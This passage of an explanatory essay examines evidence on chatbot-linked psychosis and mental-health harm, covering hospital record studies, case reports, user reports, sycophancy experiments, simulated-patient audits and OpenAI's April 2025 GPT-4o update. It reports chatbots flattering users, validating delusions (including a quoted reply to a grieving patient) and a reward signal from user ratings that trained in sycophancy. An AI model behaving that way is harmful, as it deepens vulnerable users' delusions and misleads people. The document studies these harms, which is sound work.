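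Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply is. When OpenAI had several of them judge whether the same reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians rating replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each rated half of them desirable, and 68% of the time if each rated 80% desirable. So a reply that complies with OpenAI's guide may still seem wrong to a competent psychiatrist. Any developer that uses response compliance as its safety target faces this uncertainty, and must also assume that better replies reduce the number of people harmed.

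OpenAI's scores are hard to compare over time. In October 2025, it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about self-harm or suicide. In May 2026, it reported that safe responses in long suicide and self-harm conversations had improved by 50%. A score of 95% cannot rise by 50%, so the second test must have been much harder. Anthropic's results also varied greatly with the test. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios.

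Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has warned that AI companies tend to publish what makes them look good. Raicu quotes this warning in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and points out that OpenAI put the 65–80% improvement in the subtitle of its post. The warning is fair, but OpenAI also chose to publish the figures behind "more than a million suicidal users a week", which a company concerned only with its image would be unlikely to do.

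Outsiders have confirmed part of the improvement. An MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI found that the new model handled simulated mental health crises significantly better, according to the New York Times report. A year later, however, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. It had tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced its teen mode in August 2026, and found that some of the protections had got worse.

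## Psychiatric records from Denmark and Tennessee

OpenAI can see what people type to ChatGPT but not whether they are ill, whereas psychiatrists examine their patients but seldom read the patients' conversations with chatbots. Two teams of researchers have searched hospital records for patients whose notes happened to mention AI, one in the Central Denmark Region and the other at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee.

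### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how Østergaard and two colleagues looked for such patients in the records of everyone who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched more than ten million notes on 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings suggested by ChatGPT.

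The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately, discussed their disagreements, and concluded that 38 patients had notes compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five. The others had problems such as mania, obsessions, depression or anxiety. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to learn about their symptoms, talk through their troubles or have company. Another 20 used them for practical tasks.

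All 38 patients were in psychiatric care, as the individual-vulnerability account would predict, but the records covered only psychiatric patients, so the search could not have found harm in people who had never seen a psychiatrist.

Most theories about agreeable chatbots concern delusions, but the 38 patients also included people who used a chatbot to fixate on calories or to seek relief from obsessive thoughts. A high-risk strategy that protected only people prone to psychosis would have left out most of the 38.

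Comparing the 32 constructive users with the 38 cannot show whether chatbots help as often as they harm. Staff have more reason to record that a chatbot is reinforcing a patient's delusions than that it is providing company, and nobody knows how either group would have fared without chatbots.

### Four roles for a chatbot at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues then searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients who had a psychotic diagnosis and whose notes mentioned AI.

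In the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes and judged that 28 patients had AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had made their symptoms worse. Another 17 patients used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot. A delusion about AI is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot contributed to it.

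The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each case of AI psychosis, using four categories that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had proposed. Harvard University's *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026) describes these categories.

| Category | The chatbot's role | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in someone who was previously well | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that someone already has, by reinforcing distorted ideas | 18 |
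| Co-author | Develops a harmful story together with the user over many exchanges | 0 or 1 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |

Reports differ on how to classify the last patient. The Russian science journalist Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, counts one co-author case, while the Korean blogger Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, counts none and lists one patient as unclassified. The categories also seem to overlap. A chatbot that spends three weeks helping someone elaborate a suspicion is a co-author, but it is also an amplifier if the person already had the suspicion. Nobody has yet validated the scheme clinically.

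Torous told Harvard University that what doctors see in emergency departments and clinics "seems very different" from the worries in the press. The Vanderbilt results partly support this. The 28 patients were about one in 7,700 (0.013%) of those who received mental health care. For most of them, the raters thought the chatbot had worsened an existing condition. Both findings favour the individual-vulnerability account.

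The support for the population-level account comes from the timing of the illness. Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 (18%) neutral users and eight of 28 (29%) patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Лищук reports that both differences were statistically significant, but with only 28 patients, the true share in the AI psychosis group could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

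In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard urges caution for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The advice is sensible, but it would probably have reached few of those 17 patients in time, because they had never had a psychotic episode before. A company that restricted its chatbot only for users with a known history of psychosis would have missed them too.

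### Why neither study gives a risk

It is tempting to read 0.013% as the chance that a chatbot will make a psychiatric patient psychotic. To see why it isn't, consider what has to happen before a case appears in a study like these:

recorded cases = patients × share who use chatbots × risk among those users × chance that staff record it

The studies report only the number of recorded cases and the number of patients. The other three quantities, including the risk, are unknown. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly a quarter to a half of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, but says there are few such estimates for patients.

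The estimated share of chatbot users harmed in the Danish study depends heavily on whether staff recorded harmed users more often than others. Suppose that only 10% of the patients, about 5,400 people, used a chatbot during the study. Staff mentioned chatbots in the notes of 126 patients, or about 2% of those users. If they recorded every user who came to harm, the 38 cases of harm represent 0.7% of users. If they recorded harmed users no more often than other users, the figure is 38 out of 126, or 30%. The true share is probably closer to 0.7%, since harm gives staff a reason to ask about chatbots, but the records are not enough to determine it.

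Staff in Denmark did not routinely ask about chatbots. Petrova quotes Østergaard as saying that his team was "only seeing the tip of the iceberg". *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who mention a chatbot may leave out what they told it. Østergaard is very likely right that the true number of such patients is larger, but finding more of them would not show that chatbots had caused their problems.

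The rise over time is equally hard to interpret. The Danish team found a clear increase in notes describing potentially harmful use. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology. If the share of patients using chatbots doubled and the chance of a note about it also doubled, recorded cases would quadruple with no change in the risk to each user. The same caution applies to the Vanderbilt records, where 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

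Comparing the studies with each other, or with OpenAI's estimates, is no more helpful. The Danish team's 38 patients are 0.07% of those in the records, the same percentage that OpenAI estimates for weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania. But the Danish figure covers nearly three years, includes eating disorders and anxiety, and is a share of psychiatric patients, not chatbot users. Vanderbilt's lower percentage leaves out anyone without a psychotic diagnosis.

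### What a first episode can mean

The finding about first episodes could mean that chatbots make healthy people ill, but it may instead mean that people were using chatbots when their illness was just beginning. Everyone with a long-standing psychotic illness once had a first episode, and their records would have shown no psychosis before it.

The Vanderbilt raters seem to have favoured the second reading. They classed only three patients as catalyst cases, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must have been in some other category. This is possible because, as Lehrer explains in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, the amplifier category includes prodromal symptoms, the milder changes that can precede a full psychotic episode. At least seven patients were both amplifier cases and in their first episode.

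In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes three ways chatbot use could be related to psychosis. Heavy use may be a symptom rather than a cause, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. The chatbot may bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it. Or it may make someone who was going to fall ill do so sooner or more severely. A hospital would record a first episode in all three cases.

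Early psychosis may lead people to use chatbots, whether or not the chatbots then harm them. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026), people entering a first episode often type their strange new experiences into search engines, which chatbots are now replacing. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are vulnerable to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers".

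Hospital practice could also inflate the share of first episodes. Lee points out that new patients get longer interviews, which gives staff more chance to hear about a chatbot. A man on his sixth admission may not be asked about chatbots. The patients with AI psychosis were also significantly younger than the others. Young people are probably more likely both to have first episodes and to use new technology heavily, so the two would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

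None of this rules out a causal role for chatbots. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* explains that psychosis often starts when a strong drug, a breakup or a bereavement acts on an underlying vulnerability, and suggests that a chatbot could be a new kind of trigger. In Rothman's terms, the chatbot and the vulnerability would then be parts of a single sufficient cause.

### A woman who asked for her brother

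*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a UCSF patient with several vulnerabilities. "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional, had no earlier psychosis or mania, but she had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a prescribed stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left a digital version of himself for her to find.

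She stayed up another night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" him. It told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

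Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she spent three more days in hospital.

The two episodes are like a crude experiment on one person, in which the chatbot changed while the stimulant and the lack of sleep stayed much the same. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the second episode, which arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they conclude from the logs of the first episode that the chatbot clearly helped her delusions to form. Both could be true if the first episode left her with a delusion that a few nights of poor sleep could bring back, especially once she had stopped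 her medication.

The case also shows a weakness in the individual-vulnerability account. Pierre and colleagues list factors that a careful history might uncover in people who seem to have been well, including undiagnosed psychosis, recent stress, caffeine and a willingness to suspend disbelief. An investigator with a list that long will find a vulnerability in almost anyone, so finding one explains little. A developer could not base a high-risk strategy on the list either, because grief, a sleepless night and a prescribed stimulant would identify an enormous number of users, nearly all of whom will never become psychotic. Ms. A had also worked with language models and understood how they functioned, which is supposed to be protective.

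In other cases, the chatbot seems to have played a smaller part. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but not the primary cause.

### Reports from users and their families

Hospital records miss people who never reach a psychiatrist. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or a relative, collects accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports from August 2025 to February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90.

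Clinicians who read the reports found clear signs of delusions in 102, and the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Social isolation appeared in more than half of all reports, a relationship breakdown in about a third, and a death by suicide in four. Only 18% of the users had gone to the chatbot mainly for emotional support. Similar shares had gone for companionship, for creative or leisure activities, and for help with work and study. Safeguards that apply only to therapy-like conversations could therefore start too late for many users.

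The reports probably understate earlier mental illness, and so overstate the support for the population-level account, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Only 32% of the reports mention an earlier mental illness and 6% an earlier psychotic disorder, while the raters suspected a first mental illness in 45%. Among people who reported their own experience, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% in the reports by others. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the people described, but the form probably explains much of it.

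The raters also struggled to tell which illnesses were new. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.35 for that question and 0.52 for whether delusions were present at all. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signals that do not establish prevalence or cause. It is right to limit their use in this way, because people who are angry at a chatbot have a reason to fill in the form that people whom it helped, or who had the same breakdown without one, lack.

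### Seven articles out of 119

In a review published in August 2026, Diel and colleagues found little or no research on how often chatbots' flattery, false statements or bad replies in a crisis hurt users. They screened 3,137 articles and included 119 on harms to mental health from chatbots built on large language models. Only seven of the 119 focused on AI psychosis. Six of those were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated conversations, so none measured what happened to patients.

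Emotional dependence has received more attention, with 36 articles, but most of the evidence is correlational. One survey classed more than 76% of regular users as having mild to moderate problematic use. That is thousands of times Vanderbilt's 0.013%, a gap that reflects the definitions more than the effects of chatbots. Many of the questionnaires adapt questions about smartphone or internet addiction, and researchers have not checked them against clinical assessments.

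Some of the better evidence for the individual-vulnerability account comes from a longitudinal study, which found that poor mental health predicted later problematic chatbot use, but not the other way around. Diel and colleagues treat this as an initial result that others need to replicate. The result also concerns dependence, so it is not direct evidence about psychosis.

### The missing comparison

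To estimate a relative risk, researchers need data on people who did not fall ill as well as people who did. A cohort study could provide this by measuring chatbot use among people who are well and following them to see who becomes ill. A case-control study could compare the earlier chatbot use of people who have just become ill with that of similar people who haven't.

A cohort study of psychosis would have to be large. Under the invented rates in scenarios A and B, 1,000 in 100,000 vulnerable people and 20 in 100,000 others have a first episode each year without the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk within a year, researchers would need roughly 2,200 users and 2,200 non-users from the vulnerable group, which is feasible. In the rest of the population, they would need about 110,000 of each to detect a doubled risk and more than two million of each to detect a 20%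 increase.

A study of only those young adults already considered vulnerable could therefore detect the harm in scenario B fairly soon. It could not test scenario A, because two thirds of the added cases in that scenario occur among everyone else.

A case-control study needs far fewer people because it begins with the rare cases. Suppose researchers recruited 200 people with a first episode and 400 others of the same age and sex from the same area. If 120 of the cases and 160 of the controls had been heavy chatbot users, the odds of heavy use would be 120 to 80 among the cases and 160 to 240 among the controls:

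odds ratio = (120 ÷ 80) ÷ (160 ÷ 240) = 2.25

For a rare illness, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so heavy users would have a bit more than twice the risk of other people. Researchers could calculate the odds ratio separately for people with and without a family history of psychosis, then combine the results with the incidence in each group to see where the extra cases occur. The Vanderbilt comparison groups can't be used for this because everyone in them had a psychotic diagnosis.

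Either design would have to address Sarma's first possibility, that early illness causes heavy use. Researchers would need to know how much people used chatbots before their first faint symptoms, which may have begun months earlier. People's memories of their use are unreliable, so researchers would want dated chat logs.

Sleep is harder to adjust for. If a chatbot keeps someone awake and the lost sleep causes psychosis, adjusting for sleep would hide some of the chatbot's effect. But if early psychosis causes both the insomnia and the late-night chats, not adjusting would make the chatbot appear to cause the illness. Repeated measurements starting before the heavy use would help distinguish these two cases.

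Better records would also make later studies easier. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) recommends agreed criteria for what counts as a case, a "technological history" in psychiatric assessments, and surveillance like that for the side effects of medicines. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives clinicians a structure for asking why patients use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their lives. If clinics asked every patient about chatbots, researchers could count how many use them without depending on who happened to bring the subject up.

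The closest project so far appears to be one that UCSF and Stanford University planned to start in 2026. López González reports that the researchers will compare chat logs from people with mental illness against their histories and treatment records. With dates on both, they may be able to tell whether heavy use came before or after a patient's symptoms. But the study will cover only patients, so it cannot show whether heavy users fall ill more often than other people.

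## GPT-4o and the experiments on flattery and heavy use

Another way to study how a chatbot affects people is to change it and observe its users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The update was not an experiment, but it reached both well and ill users, so it is the clearest case of one design change altering everyone's exposure at once. Researchers have also varied chatbots deliberately, in experiments with volunteers and with simulated users.

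### Five days in April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see problems with the model's behavior. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

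The sycophancy came from the stage of training that rewards the model for high-scoring replies. OpenAI combines several reward signals into the score, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this addition and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

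OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing them with everyone else. Those users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

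An A/B test compares similar people with and without an exposure at the same time, a comparison that hospital records lack. But OpenAI was measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering model should do well on all three. If it had counted the signs of psychosis or mania that it later reported in 0.07% of weekly users, it would have needed roughly 620,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase within a week. Together, the two groups would have been about 0.3% of the more than 400 million people who used ChatGPT weekly that February.

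Outsiders had little chance of detecting an effect from the full release. At the invented rates in scenarios A and B, 400 million users would have about 1,630 first psychotic episodes in five days. A 20% increase would add about 330 worldwide. A country with 1% of the users would normally have about 16 episodes, and the increase would add three, which is well within chance variation. Delusions may also take weeks to develop, and patients may take longer to reach a hospital, so the extra cases would be spread out over time.

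### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did. The company said that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not cite safety as a reason, although the family in *Raine v. OpenAI* had already sued the company over the model.

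The 0.1% figure probably understates how common attachment to GPT-4o was, because most users did not pay for ChatGPT and so could not choose the model. Even 0.1% of a user base this large could be several hundred thousand people. They had kept choosing an older model for months, some because they were attached to it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some of them reacted to its retirement. OpenAI had left GPT-4o available to software developers, so the retirement did not end all exposure to it.

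Rose thought we may presume it safe to remove an unnatural exposure, but he was thinking of things like tobacco smoke and rich diets. Removing a chatbot that someone relies on could itself cause distress. A developer that accepts the population-level account therefore has a reason to prevent dependence.

### Reported cases after May 2024

Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Far more people were using chatbots by then, which could explain the timing even if the model was no riskier. The records cover about 17 months before the release and 24 months after it. If ChatGPT averaged 100 million weekly users in the earlier period and 500 million in the later one, about 88% of all use would fall after the release. If the risk to each user stayed the same, we would then expect 24 or 25 of the 28 cases to come after it.

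These averages are rough and could hide a real increase in risk. More precise figures would still leave the cause unclear, because staff also became more aware of chatbots and newspapers began writing about them. People who used GPT-4o at different times also used different versions of it. OpenAI says it made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after its release. The April 2025 version lasted only five days, so it cannot explain delusions that developed over months with other versions.

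Tests of the models provide some evidence that GPT-4o was riskier than its successor. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) put eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a user becomes steadily more delusional. Another model scored each reply from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (agreeing with it or elaborating on it). GPT-4o averaged 1.08 and GPT-5 0.42, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.34, worse than GPT-4o. If this score were a good guide to danger, we would expect Gemini to have more cases per user than ChatGPT. We cannot test that from lists of reported cases without knowing how many people use each model.

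So the clustering is compatible with GPT-4o having caused additional illness, but this evidence is no stronger than the estimate of how many people used the model.

### Flattery and ordinary quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested flattery on people whom they had not selected for any vulnerability. They first measured how common flattery is, and found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these posts on average. This overstates the difference between chatbots and people in general, because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, which set the forum's own figure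 at 0%.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) specify that they tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's rollback in April therefore returned users to a model from a series that was already rather agreeable.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference in average ratings between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got critical ones.

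| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right, and neither did telling them that an AI had written the reply. People rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The same preference probably helped the April update pass OpenAI's A/B test.

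Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the replies must have caused these differences. It is less clear how much of the effect came from flattery. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. There was no neutral version, so some of the one-point gap may come from the critical chatbot making people feel worse about themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as support.

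The researchers conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". Adjusting for age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI hardly changed the results, which is good evidence that the effect is not confined to a small group with unusual traits of those kinds. But an average rise of one point could mean that everybody moved by one point or that a quarter of people moved by four. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, so the effect varied at least somewhat between people. The adjustments did not include psychiatric history, and the conflicts were deliberately low-stakes. The experiments support the population-level account for small, widespread harms, such as failing to apologise to a friend, but they do not show that flattery makes ordinary people delusional.

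### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both describe a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked volunteers to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, about 109 in each of the nine groups.

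On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no group that went without ChatGPT, so its results can't establish that ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused both.

The differences between light and heavy users were more worrying. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and had more signs of compulsive use. Among the heaviest tenth of users, about 98 people, socialising fell significantly and dependence rose significantly. But participants decided how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. A breakup that month, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

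Participants in the trial used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about all-night sessions like Ms. A's.

The researchers did assign the type of chatbot at random, and the type affected how much people used it. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes for text. If heavy use is harmful, a designer can therefore cause more of it without changing who uses the chatbot. However, at equal levels of use, people with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This comparison is less reliable because the voice itself affected time spent, so adjusting for time spent partly undoes the random assignment.

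Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end. Of two people who began one point apart on the four-point scale, the lonelier one typically finished about 0.88 points lonelier than the other. This mainly shows that lonely people tend to still be lonely a month later. It doesn't show that ChatGPT hurts lonely people most, which would require evidence that chatbot use changed them more than it changed others.

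The trial gave some hints that certain people may be more susceptible. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended the trial lonelier, and those who had used companion chatbots before ended it more dependent. Among people who already socialised little, personal conversations were associated with a further decline in socialising. Fang and colleagues did not design the trial to test traits like attachment, and they treat those results as exploratory. They also took their baseline measurement of dependence after the first week, so any dependence that formed in the first few days counts as pre-existing.

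Rose's warning about cigarettes applies here because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. A longer trial with a group that did not use a chatbot might lead to a different conclusion.

Phang and colleagues also used automated tools to look for emotional content in ordinary ChatGPT users' conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most people almost never showed a given emotional sign, such as seeking support, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. This concentration helps the case for a high-risk strategy, because a company can see who talks to its chatbot for hours about being alone, even though it does not know who has a history of psychosis. It would still have to establish which of those people the chatbot was harming, since it may just be keeping some of them company.

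### The audit of 810 conversations

These volunteers were unlikely to become psychotic during the research. At the invented rates used earlier, the chance that anyone in a group of 981 people would have a first episode of psychosis within four weeks is about 2%. Researchers can't ethically give sycophantic chatbots to people with psychosis to test the effects, so some use simulated patients.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* tested nine chatbots in conversations where a language model played the user. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting agreement with a harmful belief or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times per chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations of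 up to ten turns. Another language model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were highest for simulated psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They rose as conversations went on, most steeply in psychosis and mania.

The chatbots' scores also differed greatly, although all were tested with the same 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest score possible. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Because Claude models had played both the user and the judge, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

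The vulnerable users in the audit received dangerous replies from some chatbots and hardly any from others, which suggests that a developer could protect such users by changing the product, without having to identify them.

The scores cannot be read as rates of harm. The model playing the user was told to draw out unsafe replies and could end the conversation when it got one, and few real patients would try that hard. The scoring is reasonably reliable. Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges, and their individual ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's but at only 0.41 with one another's. But even perfect scoring would measure only the quality of the replies, and it is unknown how often a reply that scores 8 makes a real person worse.

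This also explains how Cheng and colleagues could find harm in ordinary users while the audit found the chatbots' behaviour less concerning when the simulated user was healthy. Suppose a healthy man asks whether he was right to leave his sister off a wedding guest list, and the chatbot assures him that he was. The Stanford experiments would count this as sycophancy, and it might keep him from reconciling with her, but a judge looking for psychiatric danger would have little reason to object. The OpenAI and MIT trial measured changes in loneliness and habits over a month. The results of all three studies are consistent with a chatbot making most people a bit more stubborn, leaving a few heavy users more isolated, and feeding the delusions of a very small number.

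### The loop in "Technological folie à deux"

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. Their simulations concerned an awkward incident at work. A man might, for example, tell a chatbot that his colleagues fell silent when he walked in. He half suspects a plot, and the wording of his question reflects that suspicion.

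Training has inclined the chatbot to agree, so it tells him, fluently and confidently, to trust his instincts. He takes this as an outside opinion because people usually underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. Now more certain, he describes the next incident as part of the plot. Because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, his stronger claim leads the next reply to go further too.

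At the same time, but more slowly, he grows attached to the chatbot because it is always available and never rejects him, and he spends less time with other people. He then has fewer friends who might tell him that his colleagues were planning his birthday.

A little invented arithmetic shows why this loop could affect people so differently. Let the man's first suspicion have a strength of 1. The chatbot reflects back a share *a* of whatever he expresses, and he adds a share *r* of what he hears to his belief. Each round trip multiplies the latest addition by *a* × *r*, so the belief eventually reaches

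1 + *ar* + (*ar*)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *ar*)

as long as *ar* is below 1. At 1 or above, it grows without limit.

| | Chatbot reflects 80% (*a* = 0.8) | Chatbot reflects 100% (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user (*r* = 0.5) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Vulnerable user (*r* = 0.9) | 3.6 | 10.0 |

Making this chatbot more agreeable strengthens the ordinary user's final belief by a fifth and nearly triples the vulnerable user's. A study of ordinary users would therefore find a modest effect, even though a psychiatrist treating vulnerable users would see severe harm. Neither *a* nor *r* alone accounts for the 10.

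Dohnány and colleagues give reasons to think that *r* varies. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, while socially anxious people may prefer a companion who cannot reject them. Isolated people may also talk to chatbots for longer. The paper's simulations are weaker support than they appear, because the researchers instructed the software playing the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Those instructions partly determined what the chatbot contributed. The researchers describe much of their proposal as speculative and say they do not know how common the loop is.

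The loop may not need a vulnerable user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this ideal reasoner could become dangerously confident in a false belief, partly because of the chatbot's sycophancy. Informing the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic did not eliminate the problem. Neither did preventing the chatbot from making false claims, since it could still mislead the user by choosing facts that suited them.

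A simpler calculation, separate from their model, shows how weak evidence can add up. Suppose someone thinks a belief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and treats each agreeing reply as 10% more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. If they count the replies as independent evidence, 100 of them will multiply the odds by about 14,000 and leave the person 93% sure. They should not count the replies as independent, since all 100 come from the same agreeable chatbot, but few people keep track of this during a conversation.

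In these models, even mentally healthy people can spiral. A model of a single conversation can't be used to estimate how many actually do.

### Whether the loop replaces the two accounts

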